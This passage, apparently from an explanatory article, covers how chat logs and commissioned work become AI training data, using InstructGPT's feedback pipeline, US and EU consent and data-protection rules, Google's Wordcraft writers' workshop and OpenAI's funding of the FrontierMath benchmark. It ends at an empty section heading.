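# Training data from user interactions and commissioned research: ethics and practice in AI development

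## How research projects and everyday use become training data

Companies that build AI models first train them on very large collections of text and images, mostly copied from the public web. They then train the models further on smaller collections that come more directly from people, such as answers written by hired experts, requests typed into a chatbot, votes on which of two replies is better, and posts on a social network. Some of these people know that they are supplying training data, while others believe they are taking part in a study, trying out a writing tool or getting help with a letter.

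Interaction data is what people produce while using a system, such as prompts, corrections, ratings, clicks and keystrokes. Commissioned research is a study, dataset or test that a company pays others to take part in or build. Either may be used to train a model. Whether a company has access to data, whether it has permission to train on it, and whether it has done so are separate questions that are easily confused.

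### Why developers want more than web text

A language model learns from web text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This makes it good at continuing documents, but not at doing what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) aimed to close the gap between these two objectives. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, and is the historical starting point for the method described below.

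The team used examples of good answers for the model to imitate, real requests, and judgements of answers. Judgements are useful because a person can often tell which of two letters is better without being able to write the ideal one. Real requests are useful because researchers guess badly at what people want. Public collections of language tasks at the time leaned towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When the team instead trained GPT-3 on two of those collections, human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% and 79% of the time. The comparison favoured InstructGPT somewhat, since the test requests came from the same source as its training requests. Raters also preferred a small InstructGPT model, trained on tens of thousands of prompts, to a GPT-3 model more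 than a hundred times its size.

### One chat, step by step

Claire, a hypothetical user in Lyon, asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about damp in a bedroom. She gives her name and address and mentions that her son has asthma. The first draft threatens legal action. She replies that this is too harsh, because she has to go on living there. The second draft is milder, so she clicks the thumbs-up and copies it.

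The company's servers log the requests, both drafts, the complaint and the click, along with an account number and the time. The company needs much of this to show Claire her chat history. Like almost any online service, the company has access to what its users type, but we can't conclude anything about training from that alone.

If the company wants training data, software first filters the logs, dropping spam, near-duplicates and chats that the company has promised not to use. If the service uses people's data unless they opt out, Claire's choice should take effect at this stage (chatbot settings differ between products and change often). In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI could train on their data. They left out customers who had built the models into working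 products. They also removed prompts with long identical openings and kept at most 200 from any one user.

The next step is de-identification, which means removing names and other details that point to a person. The InstructGPT team filtered its training prompts for such details. For Claire this would mean deleting her name and address, but a damp bedroom, a quarrel with a landlord and a boy with asthma might be enough for a neighbour to recognise her. How much must be removed may also depend on who holds the text. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, opened a consultation on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under that draft, as the privacy lawyer Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means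 each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Claire's cleaned chat might then be anonymous at an outside rating firm but still be personal data at the chatbot company, which could match it against the original log.

A person Claire never meets may now read her request and rank several answers to it. In 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers, through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and showed them between four and nine answers at a time. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters are not the users and can misread what a user meant. For example, a rater who saw only Claire's first message might well prefer the letter that threatens legal action.

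Depending on its needs, the developer may then fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A contractor writes a good letter in response to Claire's request, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. InstructGPT's dataset for this step contained about 13,000 prompts, some written by customers and others by contractors.

The rankings have a different use. They are preference data, records of which of two or more model answers a person judged better, and developers use them to train a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. Its training works on pairs. If d is the reward for one answer minus the reward for the other, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is

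p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If the mild letter scores 2.0 and the harsh one 0.5, d is 1.5 and p is about 82%. The reward model's penalty is −log p (about 0.2 here) if the rater chose the mild letter and −log(1 − p) (about 1.7) if the rater chose the harsh one. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty over all pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI's rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. In a separate check, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors they had learned from and 70% of those made by other contractors. The score is therefore only a rough measure of a particular group's preferences.

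The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, all from customers and none labeled by humans. Claire's request could therefore help train a model even if no contractor ever looked at it.

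A developer could also keep a user's request for testing. The InstructGPT team divided its data by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also had prompts in the test set. A request used this way influences which model a company releases, but no model is trained on it. Because the developer holds these requests itself, they provide a weaker test than a hold-out set in the strict sense, which is kept from the developer so that results can be checked independently.

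### What has changed since 2022

Developers still train models on examples and then on preferences, but who gives the feedback and how the model uses it have changed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) explains that the rankings may come from people or other AI models, and that developers can use direct preference optimisation instead of a reward model. This method adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

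For someone like Claire, the most important change is the attempt to train models without raters. When she said the draft was too harsh, she was already judging it, and she was better informed than a contractor could be. Researchers call this implicit feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a way to apply reinforcement learning directly to users' conversations, using their past chats and the complaints and corrections they type. It found clear improvements for individual users, although the experiments used a fixed dataset, not a live service that kept updating.

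*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It used two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS, to test whether it helps to train on what users' feedback said as well as on whether it was positive or negative. This helped on a test of short questions that people had designed for the purpose, but not on a test of longer and more complex ones. These papers give companies a reason to want whole conversations and not only thumbs-up ratings, but they don't show what any particular company does with its customers' chats.

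### Three routes into the training set

Claire was trying to get a letter written, and the data from her chat is a by-product. Anything she learned about training probably came from a settings page or the terms of service.

People who join research or test programmes differ from everyday users because someone invited them to take part. Such programmes include Google's Wordcraft workshop for professional writers and FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. There is often an invitation, contract or consent form that outsiders can compare with how the contributions were later used.

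The remaining route is content that people gave to a platform or publisher for another purpose. People post photographs and opinions for friends or the public, and authors give manuscripts to a publisher so that readers can buy them. Companies train on this material later, sometimes after many years, when the person may have forgotten it or closed the account. Meta's use of European users' public posts is one example.

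Research projects and everyday use can overlap. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which began as a university project, get answers from chatbots and vote on them, so they are both users and research contributors.

### Informed consent and American research rules

Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who was told what will be done and can refuse. The usual American source for the idea is the Belmont Report (1979), written by a national commission that Congress had set up five years earlier. The report bases consent on the principle of respect for persons and divides consent into three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should disclose their procedures and purposes, the risks and expected benefits, and the freedom to withdraw at any time. They should also make sure that people understand this information, and should not use threats or "undue influence",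 which includes excessive rewards.

The commission proposed judging disclosure by the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that taking part is not necessary for their own care and is deciding whether to help advance knowledge. Such a person may want to know more than a patient would. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information only if the study truly could not work otherwise, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was a plan to debrief people afterwards where appropriate. It warned against confusing disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator. By that standard, it would be hard to defend leaving a plan to train a commercial model out of a consent form, because training is a purpose of the study and telling people about it would rarely spoil the results.

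The Belmont Report is a statement of principles. The binding regulation is the Common Rule, which many US federal agencies share and which requires review by an institutional review board, the ethics board of a university or hospital. The version in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The agencies later revised the rule, and the changes took effect in July 2018, according to the US health department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). The *Redline of Unofficial Final Revised Common Rule* (2017), which marks the changes line by line, shows that the revision kept this limit on scope.

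Most company product studies fall outside the rule because they involve no federal money or federal regulator. The rule's definitions narrow it further. According to the University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions* (2019), research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A test of whether users like a new button may not qualify. A project may also have no "human subject" if the investigator only analyses existing records that identify nobody. A university team that receives de-identified chat logs from a company may therefore have no human subjects in the legal sense, even though thousands of people wrote the text. Many universities, under their own policies, apply the same protections regardless of who funds the research.

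### The European rules on personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers information that relates to an identifiable person, regardless of who funds its collection. It can therefore apply to both a start-up's chat logs and a state university's survey. It defines the controller as the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, personal data collected for one purpose may not be reused for an incompatible one. If the new purpose isn't based on consent or a specific law, the controller must weigh factors including the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. It must also tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it. When a company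 collects data from its own users, the only exception is for people who already have the information. For scraped data, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) would sometimes excuse a developer from informing people individually, if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. One such basis is consent, which the controller must be able to prove. The request for consent must be separate from other matters in the same document, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, including a training run that has already finished. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), also a draft, warn that a participant's agreement to join a study under research ethics does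 not always amount to valid consent to the processing of personal data.

Companies often prefer another basis, legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent if the interest outweighs the person's rights. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November 2026, require a controller to work through three steps before processing data on this basis and to document the result. For Claire's chat, the steps would run roughly as follows.

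1. The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Improving how its assistant drafts letters would probably do. Keeping chats in case they prove useful probably would not.
2. The processing must be necessary, which it is not if something less intrusive would reasonably work just as well. The company could pay people to invent requests, as OpenAI did for its very first InstructGPT models. It would answer that invented requests are a poor substitute for real ones, and the 2022 results give that answer some support.
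3. Claire's interests and rights must not override the company's. This depends on the effect on her, on what she could reasonably expect when she typed the message, and on any measures that reduce the impact.

Her son's asthma raises a separate problem because using health data is generally prohibited. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interest.

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people have a right to object when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interest. They must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. An opt-out switch that requires no reasons is more generous than the law in that respect. But the company must also tell people about the right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them,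 and a switch deep in a menu may not meet that requirement.

A research exemption is a legal provision that relaxes data protection or copyright rules for scientific research, and the GDPR contains several. It presumes that reuse for research is compatible with the original purpose. Under Article 89, researchers must have safeguards, keep personal data to a minimum, and use data that no longer identifies anyone whenever the research can be done that way. Subject to these conditions, EU or national law may limit people's rights to see, correct, restrict or object to the use of their data, so far as those rights would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. If the same processing also serves another purpose, the relaxed rules apply only to the research.

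That last limit matters a good deal for AI companies, which often do both at once. The EDPB draft reserves the research provisions for genuinely scientific work, whoever pays for it, and gives a retailer's study of its own customers for marketing as an example that does not qualify. It also applies the presumption in only one direction, so a controller may move data from a product into research without a compatibility test but must carry one out before moving data from research into a product. The definition of scientific research is itself disputed, and the European Commission has proposed adding one to the GDPR, as Wyber describes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026).

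### Four questions for every case

These rules differ in what they cover and how binding they are, and some of the cases are not covered by any of them. The same four questions apply to every case.

- What did the company or the researchers say? The wording matters, and so does the date. "To improve our services" tells a person less than "to train our models", and a notice that appears after the data has been collected cannot have informed the decision to hand it over.
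- What choice did people have? They may have had to agree first, or to object in time, or to stop using the service altogether. Sometimes nobody asked them.
- Is training shown? For InstructGPT it is, because the developers described in print which prompts they used. A clause in the terms of service shows permission at most, and a copy of the data on a company's servers shows access.
- What remedy followed? A company may change its settings, delete the data, pay compensation or do nothing. Deleting Claire's chat from the logs would leave a model that had already learned from it as it was. In a few American cases regulators have gone further and issued a model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy models or algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

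## Google's Wordcraft workshop for professional writers

In 2022 Google commissioned 13 published writers to write short stories with Wordcraft, an experimental text editor that ran on the company's language model LaMDA. Two teams at Google Research organised the workshop: PAIR, which had built the editor, and Magenta, which makes AI tools for musicians and other artists. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan et al., 2022) describes what the writers did and what they thought of the tool. The study was still little known in August 2026, when the writers came under attack for taking part.

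### How the editor worked

Wordcraft looked like an ordinary word processor in a web browser. On an empty page, a writer could ask it for story ideas. Once the page had some text, the writer could ask Wordcraft to continue it, or select a phrase and ask Wordcraft to expand on it, suggest a replacement or rewrite it as instructed, such as "to be more melodramatic". The writer could also type any other instruction into a box or discuss the story with a chatbot. Each control produced several suggestions, and the writer could insert one into the draft or save it to a list of favourites.

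LaMDA's developers had built it for conversation, not for these tasks. When a writer selected a phrase to expand, Wordcraft sent the model four worked examples, each consisting of a line of story, a request to describe something in it and a suitable answer. The writer's draft and the selected phrase came last, and LaMDA continued the pattern. This technique, called in-context learning, does not change the model, so using Wordcraft did not by itself train LaMDA. But each of these requests sent the draft to Google's model, so the company had access to the work in progress.

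The worked examples also affected the results in ways the writers could not see. The team had written them with fantasy in mind, so Wordcraft did better at fantasy than at other genres. Several examples contained the name Sarah, so the tool suggested a character named Sarah for every participant's story. LaMDA could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, including the examples, so for longer stories the software cut part of the text or some of the examples.

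### What Google commissioned

The group included novelists, poets, game designers and a comedian. Some were well known, such as Ken Liu, who had won the Hugo, Nebula and World Fantasy awards, and the bestselling novelist Robin Sloan. Four of the 13 had never used a text generator, four had experimented with models like OpenAI's early GPT-2, and four had already used such software in their writing. Ippolito and colleagues don't place the remaining writer, Aaron Winslow, in any of these categories. One participant, Joseph Mosconi, was a former Google computational linguist.

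Each writer had eight weeks to produce a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words, which the researchers considered normal for commissioned fiction. Earlier studies had given professional writers less than two hours with a tool. The team offered no tutorial and set no quota for machine-written text, to see what the writers would do on their own. The writers kept journals, in any format they liked, about what surprised or frustrated them, how they imagined the model worked and how such a tool might change their habits. The team interviewed each writer for 45 minutes at the start and again after receiving the story and journal. Two of the researchers then sorted the journals and interview notes by theme.

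In *Author's note*, Sloan (2022) described taking part in the workshop. He first tried a locked-room mystery in which the AI would play the detective, but the model lost track of what was happening within a few paragraphs. He then wrote another story that needed a long list of grisly deaths in a fantasy saga, and the AI supplied most of them. He was proud of the story and admired the researchers' candour, but he did not find the AI a useful or pleasant writing partner.

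The others used the tool in very different ways. Five built their stories largely around generated text, while Liu, Wole Talabi and Nelly Geraldine García-Rosas mostly took ideas from the tool and wrote the prose themselves. Nearly all of them found its default voice bland. When García-Rosas tried to write a lesbian romance, the tool kept suggesting a male character or turning the conversation to friendship. All 13 agreed that AI would not replace writers soon.

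Google paid the participants, but the amount is not public. The writers also signed nondisclosure agreements, according to *Authors Face Backlash For Participation In 2022 Google AI Study* (Miller, 2026). Whatever those agreements covered, they did not prevent Sloan from publishing his criticisms as soon as the stories were out.

### Consent for the stories, the feedback and the logs

The workshop produced stories, feedback and possibly logs of how the writers used the tool. Ippolito and colleagues report that participants agreed to have their stories published in a digital magazine of human-AI fiction and to let the paper use feedback from their journals and interviews. The paper mentions no other consent.

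The interaction data would include each instruction typed into Wordcraft, each message to the chatbot and each suggestion accepted or ignored. The researchers don't explain in the paper or its appendix of writers' biographies whether Google kept such records or what it was allowed to do with them. They quote some of the writers' requests, including Liu's question about a verb for bolting forward, without explaining where they got them. The requests could have come from the tool's records, but the writers may just as well have copied them into their journals. Sloan, for example, kept a log for the team, and the paper includes some of his notes.

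There is no public evidence that material from the workshop was used to train a model. Before the writers used LaMDA, its developers had trained it on public dialogue and web documents and fine-tuned it on conversations that human annotators had labelled safe and sensible. The researchers came closest to the subject when they remarked that fine-tuning on "literary" text could be promising. They were discussing why language models lack taste, which they attributed to models learning to reproduce good and bad writing alike. They did not propose using the workshop's stories, and they doubted that better training data would be enough without changes to the models.

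The stories would have been of little use as training data, because thirteen stories of at most 1,500 words come to fewer than 20,000 words, some of them written by LaMDA. The logs could have been more useful. Wordcraft repeatedly offered professional writers several versions of a passage and let them pick one, and a record of those choices would be preference data of a kind that is expensive to buy. If taste is, as the researchers put it, the ability to tell an interesting sentence from a dull one, the logs would have captured some of the writers' taste. Their possible value is a reason to ask what happened to the logs, but not evidence that Google kept them or trained on them.

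Publishing the stories on the open web also allowed anyone who scraped it, including Google and its competitors, to copy them. A writer who agrees to appear in an online magazine has not obviously agreed to this, though in practice scrapers can access the same pages as readers.

The Common Rule probably did not cover the workshop, because Google paid for it with its own money. Ippolito and colleagues do not mention an ethics review. Eugenia Triantafyllou, who lived in Athens, may have had more protection under the GDPR than the other writers.

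### The writers' worries about sources

Three of the writers, Mosconi, Allison Parrish and Ernest Hebert, were seriously concerned that they did not know where Wordcraft's suggestions came from. Professional writers who unknowingly publish someone else's sentence can lose their reputations, and the danger is greatest when the original is obscure and nobody spots the copying in time. Parrish felt obliged to search the web for each suggestion before using it.

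Other participants could recognize elements of existing work in the tool's suggestions without searching for them. García-Rosas got suggestions for stories set in the worlds of *Doctor Who* and *Avatar*, and for adding Megatron, a character from the Transformers franchise. These suggestions show that the tool could offer writers other people's creations, though LaMDA may have learned about them from fan fiction and plot summaries online rather than from the original scripts.

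Ippolito and colleagues pointed to earlier research showing that language models can memorise long passages of their training data, and called for better methods of tracing an output to its source. Wordcraft could not trace its outputs. The writers could use a search engine to check for copied wording, as Parrish did, but not to find out whose work had shaped a plot or a style.

### The dispute of August 2026

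By the summer of 2026, the literary world was already arguing about AI. Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026) describes two of the disputes. A detection service flagged the winning story in a competition at the magazine Granta as suspected AI writing, and the Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk faced a backlash after telling an audience that she asked a chatbot for help with her characters.

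Then a post on the social network Bluesky brought up the Google workshop. Miller identifies the poster as Lachance and reports calls for a boycott. Triantafyllou and Talabi made statements, and the novelist Vajra Chandrasekera, who had not taken part in the workshop, offered a partial defence. Google did not reply to Miller. Miller calls the workshop a DeepMind study, but Google's pages from 2022 credit PAIR and Magenta.

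The participants were easy to find because Ippolito and colleagues had named them, reasoning that each writer's views made most sense alongside that writer's background and published work. This was reasonable for a project that ended in a magazine with bylines. It also meant that the writers were still publicly linked to the study after public opinion had changed, a consequence few people considering a small commission in 2022 would have thought to ask about.

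### Did the writers lend Google legitimacy?

One charge against the writers is that they lent their reputations to a model trained on other people's work. The claim about training is largely right. Google wrote on the workshop's website that models like LaMDA learn from language scraped from the internet, and much of that language belongs to other people. Whether such training is lawful is a separate question, and publishers have since sued Google over it.

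Google could also benefit from the writers' reputations. ETCentric's *Google Shows Off Impressive Range of AI at NY Media Event* reports that Douglas Eck, a senior research director, demonstrated the workshop to the press. On its website, Google presented the project as an honest conversation between technologists and artists, and argued that technologists should work with the communities their inventions will affect. Thirteen paid writers chosen by Google made that claim more believable, but they had no authority to consent on behalf of the far larger number of people whose writing had gone into LaMDA.

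The natural defence of the workshop is that the writers were critical and Google did not hide it. The website quotes Sloan's complaint that the tool was too sensible and Parrish's view that AI is inherently conservative. Eck himself told the press that using LaMDA to write full stories was "a dead end", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Prototype AI Tool Does the Writing For You*. Triantafyllou worried that such tools might co-opt the identity of new writers, and Talabi pointed out that authors who write quickly for the mass market would have an incentive to use them. It is hard to read the paper and conclude that these writers were promoting Google.

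Google had commissioned the writers' criticism. Magenta's *Wordcraft Writers Workshop* explains that honest and critical feedback from creators can help researchers develop the next generation of creative tools. A writer who lists a product's faults helps improve it, perhaps more than one who praises it. The group also agreed that AI would not replace writers soon, and even this was convenient for Google because it made the technology look less threatening.

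The participants bear some responsibility for their own contributions, which were the use of their names and whatever help their feedback gave. Google chose LaMDA's training data, trained the model before they arrived, and owned the results. If all 13 had refused to take part, the scraped pages would still have been in the training data. Holding the writers answerable for the scraping would imply that anyone who knowingly works with a product is answerable for the wrongs committed in making it. That principle would also apply to the millions of people who have since used chatbots, including many who never published any criticism.

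Refusing to take part would also have had a drawback. Ippolito and colleagues complained that researchers had nearly always tested writing tools on amateurs or crowd workers, and they thought that copying might matter less to amateurs. The worry about sources is in the paper because professionals raised it. Someone who thinks companies will build these tools regardless has a good reason to want experienced writers involved. Someone who thinks a united refusal could have slowed the companies down will see the same writers as having undermined one before anyone had organized it. How harshly people judge the 13 writers seems to depend more on this disagreement than on any fact about the workshop.

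A boycott is also indiscriminate, because it gives the same treatment to a poet who had never used a text generator, a former Google employee, and writers who had used such software for years. Not all the participants have come to regret their interest in AI. In October, Sloan (2026) was still publishing advice on how to get good research reports from an AI agent.

### Did Google tell them too little?

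If the charge against Google is true, the writers are less to blame for taking part, because they were not told something important. They might have wanted to know what LaMDA was trained on and what Google would do with the text they entered into Wordcraft.

General facts about LaMDA's training were available, as Google researchers had published a paper on the model in January 2022. Triantafyllou and Talabi had both experimented with models like GPT-2, so neither was new to software that learns from large amounts of text. But this doesn't establish what they understood about LaMDA. In 2022 Talabi imagined it as a typical database with an extra layer of language rules, and Michelle Taransky pictured a many-sided die rolling next to many Google searches. These were intelligent guesses, and they suggest that no one had explained to the writers how the model worked.

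The researchers left the writers to guess how the tool worked because they wanted to see how people would approach it without coaching. In one journal question, they asked the writers how they imagined the model. The Belmont Report did not bind Google, but by its standard, this aim could justify skipping the tutorial. It would not easily justify failing to tell the writers where the training text came from, since a novelist who knew about the scraped web pages could have done the same eight-week writing exercise. Google's website does mention the scraping, but the company published it after the writers had finished, so it is not evidence of what they knew when they agreed to take part.

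More detail might not have satisfied Parrish, Mosconi and Hebert. They wanted to know where particular suggestions came from, and the researchers themselves regarded tracing those sources as an unsolved technical problem. Google could have told the writers at the outset that it could not answer this question and that they would be publishing under their own names at their own risk, but no public account shows whether anyone did.

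The charge is neither proved nor refuted for the writers' own material. A careful reader would take the consent described in the paper to cover publication and research but not training. But Ippolito and colleagues summarise that consent in a single sentence and do not reproduce the contract or the consent form, either of which might have contained a clause on logs that favoured the writers or Google. The nondisclosure agreements may make it harder for the writers to clear this up themselves. Google could do so by publishing the terms and stating whether it kept the Wordcraft logs.

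## The FrontierMath problems that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI built it, and OpenAI paid for it. Unlike the Wordcraft writers, who knew which company had hired them, many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems learned of OpenAI's involvement only after the company had used the test to promote a new model.

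### How Epoch AI built the test

By 2024 the best models scored over 90% on the usual mathematics tests, which made it hard to tell which model was better. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a much harder test. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on it, including professors, Fields medallists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. Epoch AI reportedly offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and a base rate of $2,000 a month to full-time contributors.

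Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and its answer had to be something a computer could check, such as a very large whole number or a matrix. A model had less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. A specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one. None of the six leading models Epoch AI tried solved more than 2% of the problems.

A test like this depends on secrecy, because a model trained on a problem and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to do the mathematics. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online tools such as Overleaf. A contributor working under those rules could reasonably assume that Epoch AI would not give the whole collection to an AI company.

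### From the announcement to the apology

The FrontierMath paper, published in November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that on the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI in the fifth version of the paper for its "support in creating the benchmark". That wording could mean anything from advice to full funding, and the note did not mention OpenAI's access to the problems.

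In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, that the mathematicians had not known about the connection to OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about this.

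### Who owned the problems and who could see them

Within about a week of the complaint, Epoch AI gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.) Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

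Besiroglu had reassured readers that OpenAI had not seen a separate hold-out set. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then explained that the set was still in development, so it could not have been used to check o3's December score. Epoch planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 further problems without their solutions.

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. The original problems became Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives exact figures for OpenAI's access in early 2026, excluding the few public problems.

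| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | What Epoch AI holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 problems with their solutions |

The Tier 4 arrangement is stricter, because a company cannot pay a mathematician to solve a problem without having its statement. But when Epoch AI tests a model through its developer's own service, the questions still pass through the developer's servers, just as Claire's letter to her landlord did. Epoch AI evidently takes this risk seriously for at least some companies. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that it ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through a different host, Fireworks, for data security reasons.

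Besiroglu said that the two organisations had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials for training. The contract required Epoch AI to get written permission before sharing the problems, but OpenAI, which owned them, had made only a verbal promise not to train on them. Neither the clarification nor the conflict of interest statement that Epoch AI later added to its announcement mentions the promise, and no written version of it is public.

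A spoken promise can be binding, but it is hard to prove what it covered. OpenAI's might have barred it only from training on the problems themselves, or also from writing similar problems and training on those. A written clause could have settled this and given Epoch AI something to enforce if an employee later revealed a breach. One contributing mathematician doubted that such a clause would be much comfort, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was complying, and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing.

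### How a test can help a developer who never trains on it

Suppose a company has ten candidate versions of a model, all equally good, and each would solve 25% of such problems in the long run. It tests them on 180 problems, the number in the version of FrontierMath that OpenAI used for o3. Luck alone will make the scores vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 180) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will on average come out at about 30%. A company that releases that version and reports its score has gained 5 points without training on a single problem or improving the model at all.

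If the versions really do differ, the company gains something more valuable, a way to measure progress while it is still developing a model. Its researchers can try a new training method on a small model, run the test, keep the method if the score rises, and repeat this many times a week. A rival that must wait for Epoch AI to test its finished models learns their scores but gets much less help during development. The developer could also use the worked solutions to check whether a model's reasoning is sound, and might learn from the problems which kinds of mathematics to buy more training data in. A promise not to train on the problems would still allow most of this.

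Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", and had not trained on the problems or on anything derived from or inspired by them. According to McAleese, OpenAI downloaded the set long after fixing its training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce collected this statement along with others from both sides.

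This denial is good because it is specific and covers selection as well as training. The dates make it more believable, since Epoch AI had been building the set for only a few months when o3 appeared. OpenAI also had a reason to keep the problems out of training, because a developer learns little about its model from a test that has leaked into the training data. However, the only evidence outsiders have is an employee's statement, OpenAI stood to gain a lot of publicity from a high score, and the denial does not cover the models OpenAI has built since.

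### What the later tests showed

Epoch AI published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that they were lower than OpenAI's. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) put the score at about 10%.

OpenAI and Epoch AI did not test the same thing, so the 15-point gap between their results does not prove cheating. ARC Prize, which runs a different test, distinguishes the o3 preview of December 2024 from the model that OpenAI later released, and says that the preview used close to the maximum computing power on ARC Prize's test. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had made the released model cheaper and more useful in general. Epoch AI added that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, and that OpenAI had tested o3 on the older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. These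 differences mean that both organisations could have reported their results honestly, but also that the April test did not confirm the 25%. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's tests by September 2025, though GPT-5 came very close.

A more direct way to look for the effects of access is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on held-out problems. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on the held-out ones. Epoch AI made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's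 *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the earlier GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out.

These results count against wholesale memorisation, but they can't rule out a small advantage, because a score of 42% on 53 problems has a margin of error of about 13 points. A company that used the test to find better training methods might well improve equally on both groups of problems, so the comparison would miss the kind of help that worried people most.

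Exclusive access has not kept OpenAI permanently ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By September, OpenAI was reporting 97.6% on Tier 4 for its new GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that Astra's figure stayed the same across versions of the launch announcement, while the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates.

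The 2026 scores are for a corrected version of the test. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. It corrected or removed 42% of the problems after an audit in 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, since few outsiders could check the problems for mistakes.

### Would the mathematicians have agreed?

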